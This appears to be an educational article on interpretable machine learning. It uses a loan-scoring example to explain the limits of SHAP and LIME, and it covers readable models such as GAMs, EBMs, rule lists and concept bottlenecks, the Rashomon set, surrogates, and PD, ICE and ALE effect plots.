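# Interpretable machine learning beyond SHAP and LIME

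## What do SHAP and LIME tell you about a model, and what do they leave out?

Interpretable machine learning studies how people can understand what a trained model does. Its two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction at a time by giving each input a score. Many other methods exist, and most of them address questions that a list of scores cannot answer.

A trained model is a function f that takes the values x of a set of *features*, which are input variables such as income or age, and returns a prediction f(x). Training adjusts f to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how far its predictions on past cases are from the actual outcomes. A model can fit its training cases well and fail on new ones, so developers measure its accuracy on *held-out test data*, which are cases not used in training.

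A model can score well on a test by relying on irrelevant features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. It relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. LIME's short list of influential words made this problem obvious, which the accuracy figure alone could not do.

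This section takes some of its terms from *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. A model is *interpretable by design* if people can read the model itself, as with a short list of rules. A *post hoc* explanation is produced after training, for a model that people cannot read directly. A *model-agnostic* method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model. A *local* explanation covers a single prediction, while a *global* one covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. LIME and SHAP are local, post hoc methods, and both have model-agnostic versions. Their output is a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to one prediction.

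### A lender, an applicant and two explanations

Take a lender that scores applicants by the formula

f = income − 2 × debt

with both amounts in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Ana has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. She scores 10, and the lender refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 10, and scores 30. Nobody needs software to understand this model, which makes it a good place to check what the software returns.

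LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one case, with a simpler model that people can read. It invents a few thousand variations on the data and asks the model for a prediction on each. An invented applicant with an income of 43 and a debt of 12 scores 19, for example, and one with 35 and 16 scores 3. LIME then weights each invented case by its closeness to Ana and fits a small linear model to the weighted results. In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

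$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where g is a candidate from the family G of simple models, z runs over the invented cases, π_x(z) is the weight for closeness to x, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short, for instance by capping the number of features it may use. The lender's formula is already linear, so with no penalty LIME simply recovers it: plus 1 for each thousand of income, minus 2 for each thousand of debt. Every other applicant would get the same two numbers. They are slopes, in other words, and not shares of Ana's particular result.

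When a model is curved, LIME's explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood it uses, and there is no good rule for choosing that size. According to Molnar's chapter on *LIME*, the Python software sets the width at 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, for no evident reason, and in some cases a different width reverses the sign of a feature's effect. LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated that a model might be too curved for any linear fit, even close to the case, and suggested reporting how well the fit matches the model there.

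SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a different idea. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took it from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. The score for feature i is

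$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where F is the set of all features and v(S) is the prediction to expect when only the features in S have Ana's values and the rest vary as they do in the data. The fraction looks forbidding, but it only averages over every order in which the features could arrive.

With two features there are two orders. Knowing nothing about Ana, the lender would expect a score of 30. If the lender learns her income first, the expected score becomes 40 − 2 × 10 = 20, a drop of 10, and her debt then lowers it to 10, another drop of 10. If the lender learns her debt first, the expected score becomes 50 − 2 × 15 = 20, and her income then lowers it to 10. Each feature lowers the score by 10 in either order, so income and debt each get −10. Together they make −20, the difference between Ana's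 score of 10 and the average applicant's 30.

That exact sum, which Lundberg and Lee call *local accuracy*, is one of three properties they use to argue for SHAP. Another is that a missing feature gets a score of zero. The third, consistency, is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They showed that only the Shapley formula satisfies all three. They also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if a particular set of weights replaces its hand-picked ones.

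The uniqueness result, however, holds only for a given definition of v(S). The calculation above treats income and debt as independent. Suppose instead that richer applicants tend to borrow more, so that people who earn 40 owe 8 on average, and people who owe 15 earn 60 on average. Learning Ana's income now also lowers her expected debt, and the same averaging gives income −13 and debt −7, even though the model and the applicant have not changed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two calculations agree only when features are independent, which real features seldom are.

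The explanation also depends on the comparison group. In Molnar's chapter on *Shapley Values*, a model predicts the sex of a penguin from its measurements. For one bird, bill length contributes most to the prediction when the bird is compared with all the penguins in the data, but body weight contributes most when it is compared only with its own species.

### What Ana still does not know

SHAP attributes Ana's unfavorable result equally to her income and her debt. That explanation is simple, but she can do very little with it.

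Ana cannot tell from her SHAP scores what to change. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) discusses a similar applicant, whose refusal comes with high scores for income and loan amount. Those scores don't show whether changing one of the two would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even that would fall short. This is partly because the calculation doesn't use the approval threshold, so in Ana's case SHAP explains the number 10 without reference to the threshold of 20.

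A second applicant, with an income of 60 and a debt of 15, scores 30 and gets the loan. SHAP gives income +10 and debt −10. The debt score is the same as Ana's, but this applicant's debt does not prevent approval. In case studies on real data, Fernández-Loría and colleagues also found that a feature can have a large score for the prediction without affecting the decision. A SHAP score is also not a slope, so a positive score does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, as Molnar warns.

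Ana also cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake, because neither formula includes the outcome, which here is whether people like her repay their loans. A lender could compute SHAP scores for every applicant without recording a single default. The scores describe how the model calculates its output, even when that output is badly wrong.

An attribution for one applicant also leaves out how the model works for everyone else. The lender's formula is linear, so its slopes apply to all applicants. In most models worth explaining, the effect of debt might depend on income or age, and Ana's attribution would be a poor guide to other applicants' predictions. There is a family of methods for each of these gaps.

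| Question that attribution leaves open | Family of methods | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the lender use a model that people can simply read? | Models interpretable by design | The model itself, such as a rule list or a points table |
| How does debt move the score across all applicants, and how much does accuracy depend on it? | Global feature effects and importance | A curve for each feature, or a ranking |
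| Does the same account hold for younger and older applicants? | Explanations for segments | A separate account for each describable group |
| What would have to be different for Ana to get the loan? | Counterfactual explanations | A changed application that the model approves |
| Which cases are typical, or shaped what the model learned? | Example-based explanations | Actual cases from the data |
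| For whom is the model most often wrong? | Error analysis | Groups with an unusually high error rate |

### How attribution became the habit

Despite these limitations, both methods are still widely used, especially on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like the lender's. Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 17 studies that used SHAP and 7 that used the next most common method, which is for images. Most of the studies in the review (55) used a single explanation method, while 23 combined several.

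SHAP and LIME are popular for good reasons. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that attributions are expressed in business terms rather than the model's terms. A loan officer who knows nothing about machine learning can read a bar chart showing the contributions of income and debt, and the chart keeps the same form when engineers replace the model. Computation time once limited SHAP's use, since the number of feature combinations doubles with every feature added. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) notes that faster estimators such as TreeSHAP removed much of that obstacle. The three properties probably also helped by making SHAP seem proven correct, though Lundberg and Lee proved only that no other method has all three.

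Several papers from 2025 and 2026 criticize the routine use of methods like SHAP and LIME. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that work on tabular models relies heavily on SHAP and LIME and explores the alternatives much less, even though lay readers struggle with long lists of scores. Experiments on whether attributions help people have had mixed results. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) object that most methods explain the output and ignore the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality of the model. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) go further in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, arguing that the purpose of explanation algorithms is often unclear.

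The harshest criticism comes from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). In one of its examples, a model has two yes-or-no features, A and B. Whenever A is 1, the model returns 1. When A is 0, it returns 1.5 if B is 1 and −0.5 if B is 0. If both features are 1, A alone guarantees the prediction, so A seems to explain it fully. But SHAP gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.25. A scores 0 because SHAP averages its effect over both orders in which the features can be added. Adding A first raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1, while adding it second lowers the expected prediction from 1.25 to 1, and the two effects cancel.

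Létoffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP, which seems too strong. The scores correctly divide the gap between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. The mistake is to infer from a zero score that a feature does not matter. But many readers make that inference, and SHAP charts contain no warning against it.

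The most practical of the recent criticisms concerns how features are encoded. If the lender records incomes in bands and gives the model the midpoint of each band, Ana's income of 40 falls in the band from 30 to 60 and becomes 45. If the average stays at 50, her income score shrinks from −10 to −5, even though her actual income and the formula haven't changed. The lender still refuses her, now with a score of 15.

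*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows on US census data that SHAP's importance scores depend on how features are encoded. For one person in an income-prediction task, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. Grouping age into 12 equal bands, without changing the model, lowered the weight to 0.37 and moved age to fifth place. In some cases age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Merging certain racial categories cut the importance of race to nearly zero. A lender worried about a discrimination claim could therefore hide the problem by choosing a different encoding, using steps that any analyst might take innocently and leaving the model unchanged.

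It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran a controlled test on another census dataset, explaining predictions for the same 120 people under six ways of banding age. Each change in the scores was compared with the random variation between repeated runs. SHAP's score for age moved by more than that variation in all six conditions, and LIME's did so in only two. This is weak evidence in LIME's favour, because its scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats, which made real changes harder to detect. The order of the features hardly changed for either method. Hwang and colleagues show how bad the reordering can get, but Patel shows that it is typically slight, at least for one model and one feature, so the size of a feature's score looks more fragile than its rank.

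Patel also worked out what causes the change in the sampling version of SHAP. Banding a feature is mathematically the same as explaining the original model for a slightly different person against a slightly different comparison group, as with Ana's 45. The software is working as designed, but the person reading the chart can't tell which version of Ana it describes. Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report such choices along with the scores.

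## Can the model be made readable in the first place?

Ana can check the lender's formula by hand, so an explanation adds little. Several families of models stay readable while fitting more complicated patterns than a straight line. On data in tables, some are nearly as accurate as models that nobody can read. The gap depends a lot on which unreadable models they are compared with, and those have improved greatly since 2025.

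### Models that add up curves

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) gives each feature its own curve, reads one number off each curve and adds the numbers up. A common extension also includes a few pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j) \in K} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, f_j is the curve for feature j, and K is a short list of pairs of features. The function g adapts the sum to the type of outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which lets the sum take any value while the probability p stays between 0 and 1. Each curve averages zero over the data. A heat map can show the term for each pair.

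The lender's formula is a GAM whose curves are straight lines. The constant is 30, the average score. The income curve is income − 50, and the debt curve is −2 × (debt − 10). Ana's income and debt each contribute −10, so her score is 30 − 10 − 10 = 10. These contributions are also her SHAP scores, because an additive model without pair terms already separates the contribution of each feature. If the lender replaced the debt line with a curve that stays flat up to 12 and then drops steeply, Ana could still check her score by hand.

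The best-known modern GAM is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), from the open-source library InterpretML. It fits its curves by *boosting*, which builds a model out of many small corrections. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* explains that the algorithm works on one feature at a time. All the curves start flat. The algorithm computes the residuals, which are the gaps between the actual outcomes and the current predictions, and fits a small decision tree to them using income alone. Suppose a third of applicants earn less than 45 and their outcomes average 8 points below the current prediction, while everyone else's average 4 points above. With a learning rate of 0.04, the algorithm lowers the income curve by 0.32 below 45 and raises it by 0.16 above. It then recomputes the residuals, does the same for debt, and keeps cycling through the features.

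Each tree uses one feature, so the income trees add up to a single income curve. If two features are correlated, the small steps prevent the one that comes first from absorbing most of their shared effect.

The pairs are added after the curves are finished. In lecture slides, Caruana (2020) describes freezing the curves and ranking every possible pair by how well it matches the remaining residuals. The same boosting procedure then fits only as many pairs as the user wants. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, versions since February 2024 no longer take the features strictly in turn by default, and they also smooth the curves. These changes can improve accuracy, but analysts using different versions may get different curves from the same data.

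### The asthma curve

The best-known case for readable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

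Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their risk of death fell below that of other patients. A model trained on those outcomes therefore predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would then withhold the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as removing the feature, but they worried more about similar problems that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

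Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pairs on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, including 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and once again the asthma term lowered the predicted risk. They describe how to repair the model by either deleting the term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason, and would remove or edit those terms if further investigation confirmed it.

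Making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here. The GAM with pairwise interactions reached an AUC of 0.8576, compared with 0.8493 for a boosting method and 0.8460 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

The case is good evidence that people can catch this kind of error by reading a model, but weaker evidence that they can repair it. The test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients, so a corrected model might well score worse on the test. A doctor would also have to decide how far to raise the asthma term, because the data can't determine it. Readers noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about asthma, so they could easily miss the same error in a less familiar feature.

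### Short trees and rule lists

A *rule list* is a chain of if-then statements, such as "if debt is above 20, refuse; otherwise, if income is below 35, refuse; otherwise approve". A decision tree arranges similar tests as branches. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey methods that search for the best short model of this kind. In a simple form, these methods minimize

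$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[m(x_i) \neq y_i] \; + \; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(m)$$

where m is a candidate model and the sum counts its mistakes on n past cases. Size is the number of rules or leaves, and λ sets the price of each one.

Suppose a list of two rules gets 120 of 1,000 past applicants wrong, and a list of five rules gets 105 wrong. With a penalty λ of 0.01 per rule, the short list's total is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 and the long list's is 0.105 + 0.05 = 0.155, so the short list is preferred because it has the lower total. With λ at 0.002, the totals are 0.124 and 0.115, so the long list is preferred. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases to be worth including.

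Standard tree software is greedy, meaning that it picks the best split at each step and never goes back. Optimal methods consider every candidate model, but save time by discarding whole groups of them once a bound shows that none of them can be the best. CORELS does this for rule lists and can handle hundreds of thousands of cases, but only a small number of features. GOSDT does it for trees, and SPLIT speeds up the search by optimizing only the top of the tree and finishing the rest greedily. A related method, SLIM, produces scoring systems with small whole-number points that a nurse could add up on paper.

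It is unclear whether optimal trees predict better than standard ones. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases. But Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared GOSDT with standard trees on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and found it slightly less accurate. It also took about 100 times as long to train, though its trees were much smaller. Optimality is guaranteed only for the training objective, which includes a penalty on size, and not for accuracy on new cases. Smaller trees therefore look like a more dependable benefit than better predictions.

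### Concept bottleneck models

The models above need features that already mean something to people, as debt does and a pixel does not. A *concept bottleneck model* deals with this by splitting a network into two stages. The first stage predicts concepts that people have named, and the second predicts the label from those concepts alone:

$$\hat{c} = h(x), \qquad \hat{y} = q(\hat{c})$$

A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might first score narrowing of the joint and bone spurs, then calculate severity = 1 + 3 × narrowing + 2 × spurs. For one image, the first stage gives 0.9 for narrowing and 0.1 for spurs, so the severity is 3.9. A radiologist who can plainly see spurs changes the 0.1 to 1, and the severity rises to 5.7. This correction, known as an *intervention*, fixes the prediction without retraining.

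The design requires people to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive. It also leaves the first stage as hard to read as any other network, so the radiologist can see that the spurs score was 0.1 but not why. When developers train both stages together, the concept scores can carry extra information about the label, so that the difference between narrowing scores of 0.8 and 0.9 reflects something other than narrowing. Correcting a concept score can then make the prediction worse. Concepts that keep their meaning can also help describe the groups of cases on which a model fails.

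### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use readable models whenever possible, instead of black boxes with explanations attached. A post hoc explanation only approximates the model, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. The explanation is therefore wrong about some people, who have no way of knowing this. Vidal and Ferry quote Rudin and colleagues as saying that "understandable models have understandable flaws." A readable model can also be wrong, but people can inspect its errors.

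The argument would matter much less if readable models were always far less accurate. One reason to think they needn't be is the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose loss L is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest loss achievable, L*:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, m : L(m) \le L^{*} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

The name "Rashomon set" comes from a 1950 film in which four incompatible accounts of a murder explain the events equally well. If the lender's best possible model is wrong about 10% of applicants, and the lender would accept one percentage point more, the set contains every model with an error rate up to 11%. When the set is large and varied, it may well include a short rule list, which the lender could choose while adding at most one percentage point of error. For some kinds of model, such as sparse trees, researchers can now list the whole set or much of it.

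A large Rashomon set also causes problems. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants can disagree about up to 20% of them, if they err on different people. Ana's refusal could then depend on which of two equally accurate models the lender picked. Such models can also differ in how much importance they give each feature, and *Methods Overview* points out that this makes it unclear which one to interpret. A readable model doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse, because people can easily mistake a neat rule for a fact about who repays.

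The other main reply is that the set may contain no readable model. Vidal and Ferry present Rudin's preference sympathetically, but note that more complex models often predict better and that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks. How often the set lacks a readable model is an empirical question.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Nine of the methods were for regression, which predicts a number, and seven were for classification. EBM came first in both. In regression, its lead over symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not statistically significant. In classification, the other methods performed too similarly to rank reliably, except for naive Bayes, which did badly. These results can help someone who has already decided to use a readable model, but the study included no black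 boxes, so it can't show how much predictive performance they would lose by making that choice.

TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark of 51 datasets, does include them. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1,000. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard as it stood at the end of October 2026:

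| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear models | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

A *tabular foundation model* is a network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. It takes a new dataset's training rows as input and predicts the remaining rows without further training. The other three methods in the table had their settings tuned, and several fitted versions of each were combined.

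By these ratings, LightGBM would beat EBM about 71% of the time overall, 66% in classification and 89% in regression. Much of LightGBM's lead comes from tuning, since the two are about level on default settings (1,192 for EBM and 1,184 for LightGBM). Kumo-Tabular would beat the tuned EBM about 98% of the time.

Elo reflects how often a method wins but not by how much. TabArena therefore also reports how much lower the best method's error is than each method's own error, averaged over the datasets. The figure is 20.6% for EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. On this measure, the readable model, EBM, performs slightly worse than boosted trees and much worse than the best foundation models.

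That second gap is recent. In the June 2025 results in *TabArena* (2025), LightGBM was at 1,532 and the foundation model TabPFNv2 at 1,414. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a later leaderboard on which the top foundation model is at 1,998. So the general claim that readable models match the best black boxes on tabular data has become hard to defend. It can still hold for a particular dataset, as it did for pneumonia, and a lender can check by training both kinds of model on its own records.

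Foundation models may also improve readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using foundation models to choose which pairs of features a GAM should include. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of a GAM in a single pass.

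### When a readable model stops being readable

Size limits how readable a model can be. *Methods Overview* distinguishes between models that people can read as a whole, models they can read in parts, and models whose individual predictions they can follow. Very few can be read as a whole, perhaps only the shortest trees and linear models with a handful of features. The pneumonia model can be read in parts, since a doctor can check any one of its 56 terms, but nobody can keep them all in mind at once. Caruana and colleagues call that a small model, and they also built one that predicts hospital readmission from thousands of features. It matched the best black box they tried (an AUC of 0.7833 against 0.7835), but finding an error like the asthma one would depend on somebody looking at the right curve.

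A short model can still mislead people who don't know how the data were recorded. The data behind the pneumonia model contain no heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute. For 91% of patients the recorded value was 0, which meant "normal" or "not measured". The model's heart-rate curve barely changes between 40 and 120, so readers could conclude without evidence that differences in this range don't affect risk.

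Salih and Wang (2024) argue in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* that even linear regression does not deserve its reputation for being easy to read. A coefficient gives the effect of changing one feature while all the others stay fixed, but correlated features seldom change one at a time. Analysts also often rescale the features before training, so the coefficient for debt no longer gives the effect of an extra thousand in debt. These points are fair, but they mostly concern what we can learn about the world from the model, and its arithmetic is still easy to follow. Salih and Wang also claim that linear regression cannot explain an individual prediction, which seems wrong, because Ana's two contributions of −10 explain hers.

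### Imitating a black box with a readable model

A lender that wants to keep its black box can train a *global surrogate*, a readable model that imitates it across the whole dataset. The lender runs the black box on a set of applications, records its decisions, and trains a short tree to predict those decisions instead of the actual repayments. It then measures *fidelity*, which for yes-or-no decisions is usually the share of cases where the tree and the black box agree. For numerical predictions, a common measure is

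$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (g(x_i) - f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2}$$

where f is the black box, f̄ is its average prediction and g is the surrogate.

A surrogate can have high fidelity overall and still explain none of the black box's refusals. If the black box refuses 50 of 1,000 applications, a surrogate that always predicts "approve" agrees with it on 95% of cases. A tree that reproduces 45 of the 50 refusals but also refuses 60 people whom the black box approves agrees on only 93.5%, even though it is the only one of the two that could give Ana any explanation. Measuring fidelity separately for refusals and approvals reveals the problem, because the first surrogate scores 0% on refusals and the tree scores 90%.

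Fidelity also depends on who applies. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves that if a simplified explanation is systematically wrong about some region of the data, a small shift in the population towards that region is enough to expose the error. If a recession doubles the refusals to 100 in 1,000, the fidelity of the always-approve surrogate drops to 90%, even though neither model has changed.

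Even a surrogate that does well on refusals may use different features from the black box. If postcode and income are closely related, a tree that uses only income can imitate a black box that relies on postcode. A regulator who read the tree would wrongly conclude that postcode plays no part in the decisions. To find out whether it does, the regulator would have to test the black box itself, for example by changing an applicant's postcode and checking whether the decision changes.

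If the surrogate also predicts actual repayments about as well as the black box, the lender has found a readable model in its Rashomon set. It could then use the surrogate to make the decisions, as Rudin recommends.

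## How does a model use each feature across all cases?

A regulator can change one applicant's postcode and rerun the model to see how postcode affects that applicant's prediction. Repeating the test for every applicant, over a range of postcodes, shows how the model uses postcode in general. *Methods Overview* distinguishes feature effects from feature importance. A *feature effect* is a curve showing how predictions change with the feature's value. *Feature importance* is a single number that usually measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature. The two can disagree because an overfitted model's predictions can change a lot with a feature that doesn't improve its accuracy on new cases.

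### One curve per case, and their average

Under the lender's formula, holding Ana's income at 40 and moving her debt from 0 to 20 takes her score from 40 down to 0. For an applicant with an income of 60, the score falls from 60 to 20. A line like this, drawn for one case, is an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve, which *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced. The average of all the ICE curves is an older tool, the *partial dependence* (PD) plot:

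$$\text{ICE}_i(v) = f(v, x_{i,-j}), \qquad \text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{i,-j})$$

Here j is the feature under study, v is a value to try, and x_{i,−j} is case i's values for all the other features. To draw the plot for debt, an analyst picks a grid of values, such as 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The analyst sets debt to 0 for every applicant, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions, then repeats this for each of the other values. With an average income of 50, the lender's PD line falls from 50 to 10.

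The lender's ICE curves are all parallel, so their average has the same shape as each curve. Curves with different shapes suggest an interaction, and their average may describe few of the cases well. If a feature raises the prediction for some groups and lowers it for others, the effects can cancel and leave a flat average.

A PD plot depends on the data as well as the model. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the second feature is positive in 80% of cases, PD is 0.8 wherever the first is positive. If the second feature is positive in only 50% of cases, PD there is 0.5, even though the model is the same.

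### Combinations that never occur

Overwriting a whole column can create impossible cases. In wage data, for example, age and years with the same employer rise together, so a PD plot for years of service would include 25-year-olds with 30 years of service. The training data contains no one like that, so the model's predictions for them may be nonsense.

A small example shows how much damage this can do. It has five cases, with x₁ = x₂ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The model returns x₁ + x₂, plus a bonus of 10 whenever the two features differ by more than 0.5, so no real case gets the bonus. Each row below shows one case's ICE curve for x₁, except the last, which shows the average of the five curves.

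| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0.25 | x₁ = 0.5 | x₁ = 0.75 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case with x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10.75 | 11 |
| Case with x₂ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 11.25 |
| Case with x₂ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Case with x₂ = 0.75 | 10.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Case with x₂ = 1 | 11 | 11.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Partial dependence | 4.5 | 2.75 | 1.0 | 3.25 | 5.5 |

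Only the five cells on the diagonal of the table are real cases, and for all of them the model just adds the two features. The valley in the PD plot comes entirely from six invented combinations that trigger the bonus. A reader who saw only the plot would conclude that the model predicts higher values when x₁ is extreme.

Nobody would build that bonus on purpose, with an exception described below, but flexible models can produce something like it by accident because training does little to constrain their predictions where there are no data. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 cases scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂², and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The PD plot for x₁ was much too high at low values of x₁, because the tree overestimated the outcome for combinations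 of low x₁ and high x₂, where there were no data.

Apley then added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets. These networks predicted about as well as any model could, but many of their PD plots were too inaccurate to be useful. Good test accuracy doesn't ensure accurate PD plots, because the test cases lie along the same line as the training cases.

### Adding up small differences

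A *marginal plot* avoids impossible combinations by averaging predictions only over cases that actually have a given value of x₁, but it mixes the effect of x₁ with the effects of correlated features. In the five-case example, the plot rises from 0 to 2, a slope of 2, because x₂ rises along with x₁. If the model ignored x₁ and returned only x₂, the marginal plot for x₁ would still slope upward.

Apley's solution, *accumulated local effects* (ALE), averages differences between predictions instead of the predictions themselves:

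$$\text{ALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{bin } k} \bigl[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\bigr] - c$$

The analyst divides the feature's range into bins with edges z₀, z₁, z₂, and so on. For each case, the analyst sets the feature to the upper and lower edges of the case's bin, keeps the other features fixed, and takes the difference between the two predictions. The average difference within a bin gives the slope there, and adding the averages from left to right gives the curve. In the formula, n_k is the number of cases in bin k, k(v) is the bin that contains v, and c is a constant that makes the curve average zero.

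If the bins in the example have edges at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the case at 0.5 lies in the second bin. With x₂ held at 0.5, the model returns 1.0 at the upper edge and 0.75 at the lower one, a difference of 0.25. The effect of x₂ cancels because it is the same in both predictions. Every other case also gives 0.25, since no case moves far enough to trigger the bonus. The running total is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a straight line with a slope of 1, which matches the effect of x₁ in the model.

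ALE also takes less computation than PD. It needs two predictions per case regardless of the number of bins, whereas PD needs one per case for every grid value. On census records for 30,162 people, Apley's ALE curves took about 9 seconds each with 500 bins, and the PD curves about 9 minutes each with 100 grid values. The two methods gave nearly identical curves on this data, so extrapolation doesn't always distort a PD plot.

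ALE requires someone to choose the bins. Wide bins bring back the impossible combinations. If the example had only two bins, from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.25 to 1, the case at 1 would have to move down to x₁ = 0.25 while x₂ stayed at 1, which triggers the bonus. The curve would then fall by about 2.6 across the second bin, where it should rise by 0.75. Narrow bins avoid this but contain few cases each, so the curve becomes noisy. *RHALE* (2023) chooses the bins automatically to balance the two problems. For models with a derivative, such as neural networks, *DALE* (2022) measures the slope at each real case, so even wide bins need no invented cases.

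ALE is also hard to read when features interact strongly. Apley's example is the model f = x₁ × x₂, where both features average zero and have a correlation of ρ. The PD plot for x₁ is flat, while the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1), which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. In that case x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁, so raising x₁ usually raises the product when x₁ is positive and lowers it when x₁ is negative. The response for any single case is a straight line with slope x₂, but the ALE curve joins pieces from different cases. Apley calls the dispute over which curve is better "largely academic" here, because readers need to look at the two features together.

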